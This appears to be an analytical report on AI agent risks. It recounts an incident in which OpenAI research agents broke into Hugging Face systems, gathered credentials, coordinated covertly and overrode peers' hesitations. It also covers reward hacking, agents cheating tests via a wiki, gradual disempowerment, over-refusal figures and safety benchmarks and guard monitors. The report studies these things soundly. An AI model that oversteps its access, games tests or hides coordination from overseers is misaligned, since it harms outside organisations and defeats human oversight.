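ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for building defences. That sum is a poor guide to the damage because he requested it for future protection.

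The known damage was limited to a small number of organisations and account holders, so none of this was systemic harm. The damage could have spread much further if the agents had altered public models that other companies download.

### Instrumental convergence in practice?

Much of the agents' behaviour was consistent with instrumental convergence. Although they had many different tasks, hundreds of them sought internet access, login details, and control of servers and information, none of which anyone had set as goals. OpenAI writes that some agents pursued capabilities that might be "instrumentally useful to the collective". The agents often recognised that Hugging Face lay outside their task, and nearly all of those that considered the ethics carried on anyway. Earlier tests of instrumental goals had mostly used artificial settings, whereas this incident involved another company's working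 systems.

But the thesis concerns agents with very different final goals, whereas these agents were all taking one test and trying to satisfy one scoring program. Their shared interest in access therefore doesn't show that agents with other goals would want it. The interest was also limited. The coordinator sought access because Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs in the test, and it seems to have lost interest when other agents found no connection. There is no sign of the open-ended pursuit of power that Thorstad thinks a catastrophe would require.

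The other reading emphasizes the conditions that OpenAI had created. OpenAI gave persistent agents tasks that they couldn't complete and no safe way to stop. It had also rewarded similar conduct in training. For example, one agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common during training that contributed to the research model. It now plans to reward models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

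The best evidence for this reading comes from a later OpenAI test. OpenAI gave a model ExploitGym tasks with the instructions and software that its commercial products use, and found that the tendency to compromise outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The sociotechnical account predicts a difference that large between the two settings. However, the results are preliminary, and the test may have involved a different model, because OpenAI stopped using the research model on 25 July. Better conditions also wouldn't remove the risk entirely. A hundredfold reduction would leave roughly seven attackers instead of 700, and in July a single agent's discovery was enough to draw in hundreds of others.

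The two readings are compatible. The conditions of the test explain why so many agents were looking for a way out, and instrumental reasoning explains why they looked for access and information. But the readings lead to different predictions about what would happen if OpenAI repaired the test. Researchers could check by giving the same model the same amount of time but only solvable tasks, along with an accepted way to give up. If the agents still collected login details, that would be evidence against the reading that attributes their behavior to the test's conditions.

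### A group without a single purpose

Press accounts, and the agents themselves, often referred to a "swarm". The agents divided up work and developed rules for pausing and vetoing one another's actions, but they also got in each other's way. One complained that another group's traffic was blocking its work and that the group had ignored requests to pause. Agents sometimes overwrote shared files, and by 13 July some had begun signing their messages because of confusion over who was speaking.

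Some agents refused to take part. After reading the board, one concluded that the activity was "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner, and the agent that had proposed it dropped the idea. In a few cases, agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

Refusals were rare, though, and some agents' scruples didn't last. One agent recognised that it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human in their reasoning, and none did. The disagreements among agents are good evidence against a single mind with a settled plan, but they are less reassuring about safety, because the attack still succeeded.

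### What the investigators could not establish

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on events from 7 to 13 July. Their records covered a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the main message board, so they are unlikely to have missed the main course of events. Their interpretation is less certain because they relied on AI agents to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught it making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

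They also could not run the research model. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The evidence about training, early warnings and safeguards therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI, whose own conduct is in question. This affects the second reading most, because it depends heavily on that evidence.

OpenAI could remove confidential information from the outside report. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that while writing they were conscious of not wanting to discourage others from inviting investigators.

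### Rare accident or wider pattern?

OpenAI's report describes a rare combination of events, but its public summary calls the incident a "warning shot" for the world. Outside reactions were also divided. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* that it exposed a large blind spot in AI policy. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications. The security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that OpenAI's announcement was publicity first and an admission second. Hugging Face had reported the attack five days before OpenAI did, so the event itself wasn't a stunt, though Hutchins may be right about the announcement's tone.

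Politicians have focused on OpenAI's decisions. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry, called the company's handling of the test "reckless" and objected that its report left out details, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* reports that a group of 42 state attorneys general had already begun a broader investigation. OpenAI has asked Congress to require written notice whenever a model bypasses security controls.

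Later findings make the incident look less isolated. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In September, researchers reported that OpenAI agents had taken over a German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages so they could cheat on tests. Satter and Seetharaman reported that one researcher then counted 18 more undisclosed sites that agents had used between May and July.

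Fortune (2026) reported that researchers think these messages came from a separate group of agents, which had permission to use the web and so didn't have to escape from anything. Leaving messages on a wiki is far less serious than breaking into a company's servers, but it suggests that unauthorised cooperation between agents didn't depend on the particular lapses behind the July attack. It would help to know whether those agents' tasks were solvable. If most were, impossible tasks would explain less of the agents' behaviour than OpenAI's account implies.

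## Gradual disempowerment, lock-in and irreversible harm

Hugging Face could lock out its intruders once it noticed them. Some researchers worry about changes that nobody may be able to undo by the time people notice them. The best-known account is gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose their influence over society bit by bit as AI systems take over work and decisions.

### Losing influence without a takeover

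In a position paper, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems become better and cheaper at most of this work, institutions will need people less, and people will have less power to insist on good treatment. This can happen without any AI system seeking power, as long as each firm or agency does better by using AI. Chan and colleagues had described a similar process more briefly.

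Workers influence what firms produce by spending their wages. If machines do the work, firms lose a reason to make what former workers need. Managers may also let the machines make decisions about investment and hiring.

In the past, a cultural movement whose ideas left its members unable to work or raise children tended to lose out to others, which limited how far such ideas spread. AI systems can write, compose and keep people company without depending on anyone's health, so ideas that are bad for people could now spread further.

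A government that taxes automated firms and runs its offices and police with AI has less to lose by ignoring its citizens. Elections might continue while AI systems draft the laws, apply them and advise the politicians who vote on them.

Losses of influence in one area could also speed up losses in the others. Firms that profit from automation can pay for lobbying and persuasion, and a public that comes to see human judgement as slow or unsafe will object less when officials lose their role. The harm would compound, because each loss makes the next one harder to resist.

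Gradual disempowerment does not require a system that plans far ahead, so the thesis fits the sociotechnical account better than it fits instrumental convergence. METR's time horizons are still relevant, because firms can replace people in more jobs as models complete longer tasks.

The change might begin with people who use AI, before any AI agents work on their own. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use language models, suggests that teams of people and AI assistants may outcompete people working without AI. Employers might prefer these teams' work for its speed even if it drifts away from the members' values.

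### Sudden collapse or comfortable decline

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two routes to human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. The decisive route is a single abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. The accumulative route is a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

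Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have ruined public debate, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, and governments that no longer trust one another can't organise a response.

The same attack might have done no lasting damage a few years earlier. Suppose a society can absorb a shock of size 100, but loses 5 units of that capacity every year. It would survive a shock of size 60 in year seven, when its capacity is 65, but the same shock would make it collapse in year nine, when its capacity is 55.

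Disempowerment might not end in a disaster that everyone would notice, as Kasirzadeh's route does. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost any real say in where civilisation is going.

One objection to the accumulative route is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That is good evidence that a crisis can spread worldwide, but little evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most of the disrupted economies recovered.

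### Would people let it happen?

The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives reasons to doubt that people as a whole would lose economic power. If machines do all the work and earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. AI advisers could invest the money for them, and governments could tax anything AI systems did earn. On this view, the more likely danger is that a few owners and officials become extremely powerful.

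A defender of the thesis can answer that ownership depends on a state willing to enforce it, and that collecting money in someone's name doesn't give that person control over it. Britain's tax office is still nominally His Majesty's, but he has no say in how the government spends the revenue. The analogy is imperfect because English kings lost much of their power through a civil war, an execution and a revolution, which looks more like a takeover than a gradual loss of control.

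The essay also predicts that competition will correct some of the damage, because people whom AI products exploit will visibly do badly and others will copy those who do well. That could work for an addictive app, which harms the person who chose it. It works less well if handing over control helps each firm now but harms everyone later, because a cautious firm may lose its customers before it benefits from its caution.

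Governments could step in, and according to the essay, only a few states and companies lead in AI. Their leaders would have strong reasons to agree on limits if they saw that they were losing power. They might still not agree on who should give up what, or they might accept a deal that keeps them rich for life and leaves the problem to their successors.

A slow change should also give institutions time to adapt. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that the losses may be too subtle to detect before people have ceded authority. Which is right probably depends on how closely the area is measured. Job losses can show up in monthly unemployment figures, but no government publishes how often its officials overrule their software.

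Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the scenarios of both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, as if people would not resist their own decline. His counterexamples include the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to follow different paths, which would make a uniform worldwide loss of human power less likely.

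Resistance does seem likely, but these examples are weaker evidence that it would succeed. The Luddites did not stop the power loom. A strike works when employers need the strikers, and the thesis is that this need will disappear. Jedlička's own account of lock-in also gives a reason for doubt, since he suggests that workers and firms whose livelihoods depend on AI could become a powerful group with an interest in defending it.

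The thesis doesn't specify how fast people would lose influence or when the loss would become permanent, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* calls for a formal framework to define the concept. Much of the disagreement also depends on what "aligned" means. An AI system that does what its developer wants could still faithfully serve a ministry that neglects the public. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that if developers solve alignment, everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. This is one reader's rough estimate, but nobody has a model good enough to give a better one.

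### Beliefs that feed on themselves

People must believe that something is wrong before they will try to reverse it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies how language models might keep them from recognising the problem. Models learn from what people write, people pick up opinions from the models, and developers train new models on what those people write next. People can therefore take a model's output as new evidence for an opinion the model learned from them, and training can likewise treat an opinion people got from a model as new evidence.

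In their mathematical version, one language model and $N-1$ users try to estimate an unknown number. All of them take noisy measurements. The users report their beliefs to the model, which combines them and sends back an answer. Let $\lambda_1$ be the weight that the model gives to each user's belief, and $\lambda_2$ the weight that each user gives to the model's answer. The group almost surely settles on a false value if

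$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2>1.$$

Suppose there are 100 users. If both weights are 0.095, an opinion that travels from the users to the model and back returns at about 90 per cent of its earlier strength, so its influence fades. If both are 0.105, it returns at about 110 per cent, and the earliest measurements, including their errors, keep gaining influence faster than new measurements can correct them.

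The theorem doesn't specify how wrong the group will be. The early errors of 100 people partly cancel out, so the group's final belief might be nearly right, although it would have stopped learning. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group, and that fact-checking can weaken the loop.

The researchers next used a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to simulate 100 people who consulted an "authority" that drew its views from them. On four contested topics, such as whether population decline is good for the young, their opinions converged near one end of the scale. This is weak evidence about real people, because the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new facts about the world.

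The real-world data came from WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts users mentioned and measured how varied they were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

They also checked whether variety began to fall faster when a new version of a model arrived. It did on their main measure at all three updates for which they had data. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures of variety fell after updates, but only two falls were statistically significant.

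Qiu and colleagues acknowledge they don't know why the drops occurred. People might simply bring different tasks to a new version of the chatbot. The topics people discuss with it are also only indirect evidence of their beliefs, and a year of conversations can't show that a belief has become hard to change. The study therefore gives some reason to suspect a feedback loop but doesn't show lock-in among real users.

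### Five ways a change can be hard to undo

People call many different things irreversible, and they need different remedies.

| What has changed | Example | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Something no longer exists | An agent deletes the only copy of an archive | Nothing can restore it, though people may be able to make a substitute |
| People have lost a skill | Caseworkers can no longer judge a claim without software | Time to practise, and somebody who can still teach it |
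| An organisation depends on a system | A hospital's records work with only one supplier's agents | Money to move everything while the hospital stays open |
| Power has shifted | Shops depend on a competitor for their supplies | The consent or defeat of whoever gained the power |
| Beliefs or tastes have changed | A recommender has changed what its users enjoy | Users who want their earlier tastes back |

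Only the deletion of the archive is strictly irreversible. Dependence can usually be reversed at a cost, which tends to grow as more people build on the same choice. Jedlička gives the example of British railways, where companies laid track of different widths until the Gauge Act of 1846 set a standard. Once most trains and track fit a standard, switching to a better width may not be worth the expense.

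Shifts in power and belief are more troubling because they affect the people who would have to repair the harm. A hospital that regrets its contract can start saving to leave it. But the public may lose the power to fix a problem it recognizes, or its beliefs may change so that it no longer sees a problem. Carroll and colleagues' long-horizon recommender served users' new tastes well but not their original ones. Calling that change a harm requires first deciding which tastes count.

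### What permanence adds to severity

Risk assessments often multiply the size of a harm by its probability. Two harms can be equally large and equally likely in their first year and still differ greatly in total, because people can stop only one of them.

Suppose one harm does 10 units of damage a year and people stop it after three years, for a total of 30. Another does only 4 units a year, but nobody can stop it for 50 years, so the total is 200. An assessor who looked only at the first year would wrongly rank the first harm as worse.

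Discounting narrows the gap. If each year's harm falls at the end of the year, the totals in present value are:

| Annual discount rate | 10 a year for 3 years | 4 a year for 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30.0 | 200.0 |
| 3% | 28.3 | 102.9 |
| 5% | 27.2 | 73.0 |
| 10% | 24.9 | 39.7 |
| 20% | 21.1 | 20.0 |

The ranking of the two harms reverses at a discount rate between 18 and 19 per cent, far above the rates governments normally use for public projects. Delay makes a bigger difference at ordinary rates. If the lasting harm began 20 years from now, its present value at 5 per cent would fall from 73.0 to 27.5, almost level with that of the short harm.

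Uncertainty can also change which harm ranks as worse. If the short harm is certain and there is no discounting, the lasting harm is greater in expectation only if its probability is above 15 per cent. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, its probability would have to be above about 37 per cent.

People may also be wrong to think a harm can't be stopped. If there were a 10 per cent chance each year of finding a way to end the harm, its expected total would fall from 200 to about 40. Discounting the harm at 10 per cent a year would have nearly the same effect, because both give each year about a tenth less weight than the year before. Much of the dispute over gradual disempowerment is in effect about how large the yearly chance of ending a harm is. Jedlička's examples of resistance suggest it is substantial, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect it to shrink as people lose the means to resist.

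### The cost of closing off a choice

Irreversibility matters even before any damage occurs, because it prevents people from acting on what they learn later. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that the total expected loss from an irreversible step is therefore greater than its expected damage.

Suppose a city can replace its building inspectors with AI software and save 10 in the first year. After that, the software is equally likely to bring further savings of 100 or losses of 80. The inspectors will find other jobs, and the city won't be able to get them back. Replacing them now has an expected value of

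$$10+\tfrac12(100)-\tfrac12(80)=20,$$

which looks better than never replacing them. But the city could also wait a year and watch how the software performs elsewhere. It would lose the first year's saving, then replace its inspectors only if the results were good. Waiting is worth $\tfrac12(100)=50$.

The 20 already includes the expected damage of 40. If the city had no chance to learn, waiting would be worth only 10, and the city should go ahead at once. The chance to learn adds 40 to the value of waiting. Economists call this benefit, which the city loses by going ahead, an option value. If the inspectors could return at no cost, the city could install the software immediately and remove it if it failed, for an expected value of 60.

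The argument would favour going ahead despite the risk if the first year's saving were above 40. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, for instance if overworked inspectors miss a fault and a building collapses. If every city waits for the others, none learns anything. A trial in one district, with the inspectors still employed, would give the city evidence and leave both options open.

Arrow, Fisher and Henry's reasoning also depends on someone still being able to act on the information. If the company that sells the software gains enough influence to stop the city from removing it, the city may learn that it made a mistake but be unable to correct it. A shift in power can therefore eliminate the value of waiting even when the software is easy to uninstall.

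### Locked in by reversible steps

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message. Only 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer.

The figure has limits. Claude made the classifications, and Anthropic couldn't always tell whether an action was real or part of a test. The data cover only one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their work.

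A small share of actions can also affect a large share of tasks. If irreversible actions were spread at random, about 55 per cent of tasks with 100 actions would include at least one. The true share is probably lower, because such actions are likely to cluster in certain tasks. Anthropic couldn't check this because it couldn't reconstruct the sequences that the actions in this dataset belonged to.

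A series of reversible actions can produce a situation that is very hard to reverse. Suppose a benefits office has twelve caseworkers. Each month it gives a twelfth of its cases to an AI agent, and one caseworker leaves. After the first month, the office could easily reverse the change, because the eleven remaining caseworkers could train a replacement. By the end of the year, nobody is left to do the training. An auditor who checked whether each transfer could be reversed might still answer yes for most of the year. An email to a customer would fail the same test because it can't be unsent, even though it would probably do no harm.

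Influence can build up similarly even if an AI system only gives advice. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that such a system gains influence as its user stops second-guessing it. Suppose a user goes from checking nine answers out of ten to checking one out of ten. The share of bad answers that go unchecked rises from 10 to 90 per cent, even though the answers are no worse. A pre-launch test that finds no single answer very harmful would miss this, because the user's habits change only after launch.

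Current risk frameworks treat reversibility differently. Anthropic recorded it as a property of each action, separately from a risk score of 1 to 10. Kasirzadeh observes that writers usually build it into severity by asking whether a civilisation could recover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separately scores how much influence people have in a given situation and how likely they are to avoid losing it permanently. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) rates gradual loss of control on seven dimensions, which include intent and whether several AI systems are involved, but not reversibility. European law mentions irreversibility in some of its definitions.

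Separate scores seem the best of these approaches for slow harm, because a bad situation that people can leave calls for a different response from a tolerable one that they can't. But the scores would need to describe the overall situation of an office or a society, since its latest action may reveal very little about that. The benefits office could switch its agent off for a week each year and record how many cases its staff could handle. If the number fell every year, the office would be losing its ability to work without the agent, even if every transfer had looked reversible.

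## Detecting harm that no single action reveals

No single transfer of cases revealed the harm in the benefits office, and agents can create the same problem within a single task. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was setting up a programming project and tried to change the version of Python that the whole computer relied on. The change would have got the project running but broken other software, and the repair could have meant reinstalling the system.

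### Judging steps and judging whole runs

Step-level judgement assesses whether one action is acceptable, given the information available when the agent proposes it. Run-level judgement covers the complete record of a task: the instructions, every action, what each tool returned and the final state of the files or accounts. A step-level check can stop an action before it does damage. A run-level check comes too late for that, but it can reveal harm that results from a combination of details. The hazards in *SEAM* (2026), a test for agents that operate a computer, are visible only to a reader who connects two facts that are harmless separately, such as a guest's nut allergy and an order for walnut cake.

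Lia and Dipta's tests showed that a run can complete its task and still include a violation. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes a successful run in which every step was also reasonable on its own.

A model can also recognise that a run went wrong without being able to find where. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gave models the records of 596 runs, averaging 24 steps, in which nobody had attacked the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 80 out of 100 at telling unsafe runs from safe ones, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. When it also had to locate the unsafe steps to within three steps and name the exact type of mistake, it scored 36.

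### LPS-Bench and BLINDSPOT

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *LPS-BENCH*, tested 13 models on 570 cases with simulated tools. In some cases an ordinary user gives vague or flawed instructions, and in others a malicious user tries to steer the agent into doing harm. Another AI model read each complete run and judged it against criteria written for that case. Human reviewers agreed with each other on 210 runs, and this model's verdict matched theirs on 202 of them.

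A run counted as safe only if every step met the criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 96 per cent of runs safe against malicious users but only 59 per cent with ordinary ones. Models did worst when requests left out details. In one case, a user asks for theatre tickets for "the product leads" and wants to pay with the card from last time, but never says who the product leads are. A safe agent would ask for their names. The 13 models were safe in an average of 7 per cent of runs on cases like this. Newer models have since replaced those 13, so the figures are a poor guide to current agents, but the gap between how well agents resist attackers and how well they notice ordinary ambiguities is worth testing again.

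*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) sorted more than 2,500 runs, averaging 14.7 turns of conversation, into five outcomes: the agent completed a permitted task safely, correctly refused a prohibited one, completed a prohibited one, or refused a harmless one, or the run broke down before reaching a result. Separating correct refusals from mistaken ones matters because an agent that refuses everything would otherwise look perfectly safe. Claude Opus 4.6 completed only 4 per cent of the prohibited tasks, but also only 74 per cent of closely matched harmless ones.

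Most of the simulated users were adversaries who adapted to the agent's replies. The share of unsafe runs rose as they got more turns:

| Model | 1 turn | 4 turns | 8 turns | Full conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 11% | 17% | 22% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 18% | 35% | 47% | 58% |

A short test would have underestimated the danger. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) found a similar increase when it extended 180 adversarial scenarios from four turns to ten. But longer conversations also give an attacker more attempts. When Asif and colleagues stopped the simulated user from seeing the agent's previous reply, GPT-4o's unsafe rate halved to 11 per cent. The rise with length therefore comes partly from the attacker's persistence and isn't evidence that agents become harmful by themselves.

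Asif and colleagues also plot when failures appeared in 16 unsafe runs. None appeared in the first four turns, and half had appeared by turn 11. These 16 runs can't be typical, since several models in the main results failed in the first turn.

### Forecasting the rest of a run

A guard model watches an agent and blocks actions that it judges unsafe. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trained one to combine the speed of checking single steps with some of the context that comes from checking a whole run. The researchers cut simulated runs off partway and labelled each of the 75,180 resulting fragments by how dangerous it was. The guard learned to write a short forecast of what would happen next, then use it to judge the fragment.

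Across four tests, agents without a guard behaved unsafely or fell for attacks in an average of 40 per cent of cases. Six other defences reduced this to an average of 23 per cent, and the new guard reduced it to 7 per cent. On three of the tests, leaving the forecasting task out of training raised the guard's failure rate from 7 to 15 per cent, which is good evidence that the forecasts helped.

The guard did much worse when it was given only the beginning of a run. On LPS-Bench the unsafe rate was 50 per cent when the guard had the first quarter of the run, 28 per cent when it had half, and 7.5 per cent when it had everything. One rival guard did better when given only the first quarter. The full-run result may also overstate how well the method works, because Xiong and colleagues based part of their training data on almost the same list of mistakes that LPS-Bench tests. Their forecasts cover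 only the rest of one task, so the experiment did not test whether the guard could foresee harm months later.

### Safety instructions from many turns earlier

An agent can become less safe over a long conversation even without an attacker. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 103 cases in which a user sets a task with a safety condition, such as deleting a file only after backing it up. The conversation then turns to harmless subjects, such as the literature of Kyoto, for 56 to 160 messages before the user asks the agent to resume the task, with or without repeating the condition.

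GPT-5.5 finished the task unsafely in 1.0 per cent of runs with a reminder repeating the condition, compared with 12.4 per cent without it. Shen and colleagues' main measure is the share of matched pairs in which the agent was safe with the reminder and unsafe without it. This share was 11.5 per cent for GPT-5.5 and ranged from 6.8 to 27.8 per cent across seven models.

They also ran short versions of every case to check whether the length of the conversation mattered. Without the reminder, GPT-5.5's rate of safe completion rose by 1.0 percentage point after a short history but fell by 12.4 points after a long one, an extra loss of 13.4 points with length. All seven models showed an extra loss of this kind. The agents kept working on the task but lost track of the condition attached to it, which is a different failure from pursuing a hidden long-term goal.

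Shen and colleagues add a mathematical argument about what happens if an agent keeps getting opportunities to break a rule. Let $\varepsilon_k$ be the least that the risk can be at opportunity $k$, given that the agent has kept the rule so far. Then

$$P(\text{no violation in } n \text{ opportunities}) \le \prod_{k=1}^{n}(1-\varepsilon_k) \le e^{-(\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2+\dots+\varepsilon_n)}.$$

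If the sum in the exponent grows without limit, the right-hand side falls to zero, so a violation is almost certain in the end. A constant risk has this effect, and so does a risk that shrinks too slowly. If the risk shrinks fast enough, the sum stays finite and the agent may never break the rule:

| Risk at opportunity $k$ | Violation within 10 | Violation within 100 | Violation ever |
|---|---|---|---|
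| Always 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| $1/(k+1)$ | 91% | 99% | 100% |
| $1/(k+1)^2$ | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The proof is sound, but whether real agents meet its condition has to be tested. The 11.5 per cent doesn't settle this, because it comes from many different tasks, not repeated tests of one rule. GPT-5.5 might nearly always fail on a few tasks and never on the rest. In BLINDSPOT, GPT-4o's risk fell from 5 per cent in the first turn to about 1 per cent a turn after the eighth. The risk could really shrink over time, or the easiest targets could already have failed. METR's curves have the same ambiguity. Repeating the rule can also change the risk. When Shen and colleagues added a system that stored each safety condition, restated it when the task resumed and checked actions against it, GPT-5.5 had no unsafe completions in 515 runs.

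### What a test of slow harm would need

All these tests end when the task or conversation does. Chen, Liao and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks focus on immediate violations and omit delayed or cumulative harms. For their own experiment, they picked 44 tasks with long-term risks from an existing test, partly by asking whether an action would make later problems harder to detect. But an AI model judged whether the agent had followed the safety policy, and nobody observed any later problems. The unguarded agent already complied in 93 per cent of the tasks, so even a perfect guard could have improved the outcome in only three.

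A test of slow harm would have to let consequences persist between runs, include people other than the user, and keep measuring after the agent has finished. *MemHarmBench* (2026) meets some of these requirements. It plants a malicious rule in an agent's memory in one session and checks whether the rule affects decisions about other parties in the next. But it describes its results as proxies for potential harm and doesn't measure real-world consequences.

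A fuller test might put an agent in charge of repairs to 200 simulated flats and score it on each month's spending. Each monthly run would start with the buildings as the previous one left them. Postponing a roof repair would look sensible in any single month, but the leak might reach a neighbour's ceiling half a year later. The researchers would remove the agent after two years, continue the simulation for a third and add up the losses of tenants and neighbours. They could then repeat the whole simulation with a manager that followed a fixed maintenance schedule. The difference in losses would be the harm or benefit due to the agent.

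### What would have happened without the agent?

Outside a simulation, nobody can run the same three years twice. Some flats would have leaked anyway, and no single leak shows whether the agent caused it, so the question has to be answered statistically.

Suppose a benefits agency refuses 2.0 per cent of valid claims, and an AI agent would raise this to 2.4 per cent. The simplest check is to compare the rates before and after the agency starts using the agent, but a recession or a new law could also change the rate. Comparing offices that use the agent with offices that don't helps, because those events should affect both groups, especially if the agency chose at random which offices use the agent.

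The number of claims needed in each group is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if the agent makes no difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance, or "power", of detecting a real difference of this size. For 2.0 and 2.4 per cent the answer is about 21,000.

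| Rate with the agent | Claims needed in each group | Time at 1,000 a month in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0% | 3,800 | 4 months |
| 2.4% | 21,000 | 21 months |
| 2.2% | 81,000 | Nearly 7 years |
| 2.1% | 315,000 | 26 years |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of claims needed to detect it. In the 21 months it takes to detect the rise to 2.4 per cent, the agent would wrongly refuse about 84 extra people in its group alone. The formula also assumes the offices are otherwise alike. If their normal rates typically vary by 0.6 percentage points and each office contributes 1,000 claims, the number of claims needed rises to about 60,000.

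Staggering the agent's introduction controls for much of this variation. The agency gives the agent to a few offices at a time, in random order, and compares the change in those offices with the change in offices still waiting for it. If wrongful refusals rise from 2.0 to 2.7 per cent in offices with the agent and from 2.1 to 2.4 per cent in the others, the estimated effect is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 percentage points. Shen and colleagues' calculation with short and long conversations has the same form.

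A running total can expose a small, persistent shift sooner if the agency knows the baseline well. At 1,000 claims a month, it expects 20 wrongful refusals without the agent and 24 with it. Chance alone often moves the monthly count by four or five, so a month with 24 means little. The agency could instead track

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - 22),$$

where $x_t$ is the number of wrongful refusals in month $t$ and 22 is halfway between the two expected counts. The total usually stays near zero at the old rate and climbs by about two a month at the new one. An alarm at 20 would catch the shift after about ten months on average and give a false alarm roughly once in 25 years. This beats the 21 months above mainly because it treats the old rate as known. It would react to a recession in exactly the same way, so an alarm is a reason to investigate and doesn't by itself identify the agent as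 the cause.

Little published monitoring of deployed agents follows outcomes in this way. Wang, Hou and colleagues drew on safety audits of office agents for HINTBench, but they released 60 reconstructed cases and did not report how often the audited agents failed. Anthropic's study of nearly a million tool calls recorded what its agents did, but not what happened to people afterwards. The best example to follow is still the research on German petrol stations, where adoption was staggered and the data continued long enough to reveal the delay.

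### When no comparison group remains

Comparing users of an agent with non-users can fail even before everyone has adopted it. Suppose rent-setting software raises rents by 5 per cent at the landlords who use it. Their rivals then face less competition and raise rents by 3 per cent. Comparing the two groups gives an effect of 2 per cent, although all tenants are paying at least 3 per cent more. Once every landlord uses the software, there are no non-users left to compare. Researchers must then rely on earlier years, when wages and the supply of housing were different, or on an economic model, as in the estimates for RealPage.

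Keeping the software out of some whole towns would preserve a comparison group, provided that the effects don't spread between towns. The comparison would be less precise than the sample-size formula implies, because ten towns with thousands of tenants each are still only ten separate markets.

Switching an agent off for a while to measure its effect can give the wrong answer if people have come to depend on it. Suppose the benefits agency's staff wrongly refused 2.0 per cent of valid claims before the agent arrived, the agent refuses 2.4 per cent, and staff who are out of practice now refuse 4.0 per cent. A trial week without the agent would make it look as if the agent prevents 1.6 wrongful refusals per hundred valid claims. Only the records from before its introduction would show that staff used to wrongly refuse fewer valid claims than the agent does.

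## Attributing delayed harm under European law

Comparing offices or towns can show that an agent harmed a group of people, but a court hearing a compensation claim has to decide whether the agent harmed the person suing. This is much harder when the harm is small, slow and common.

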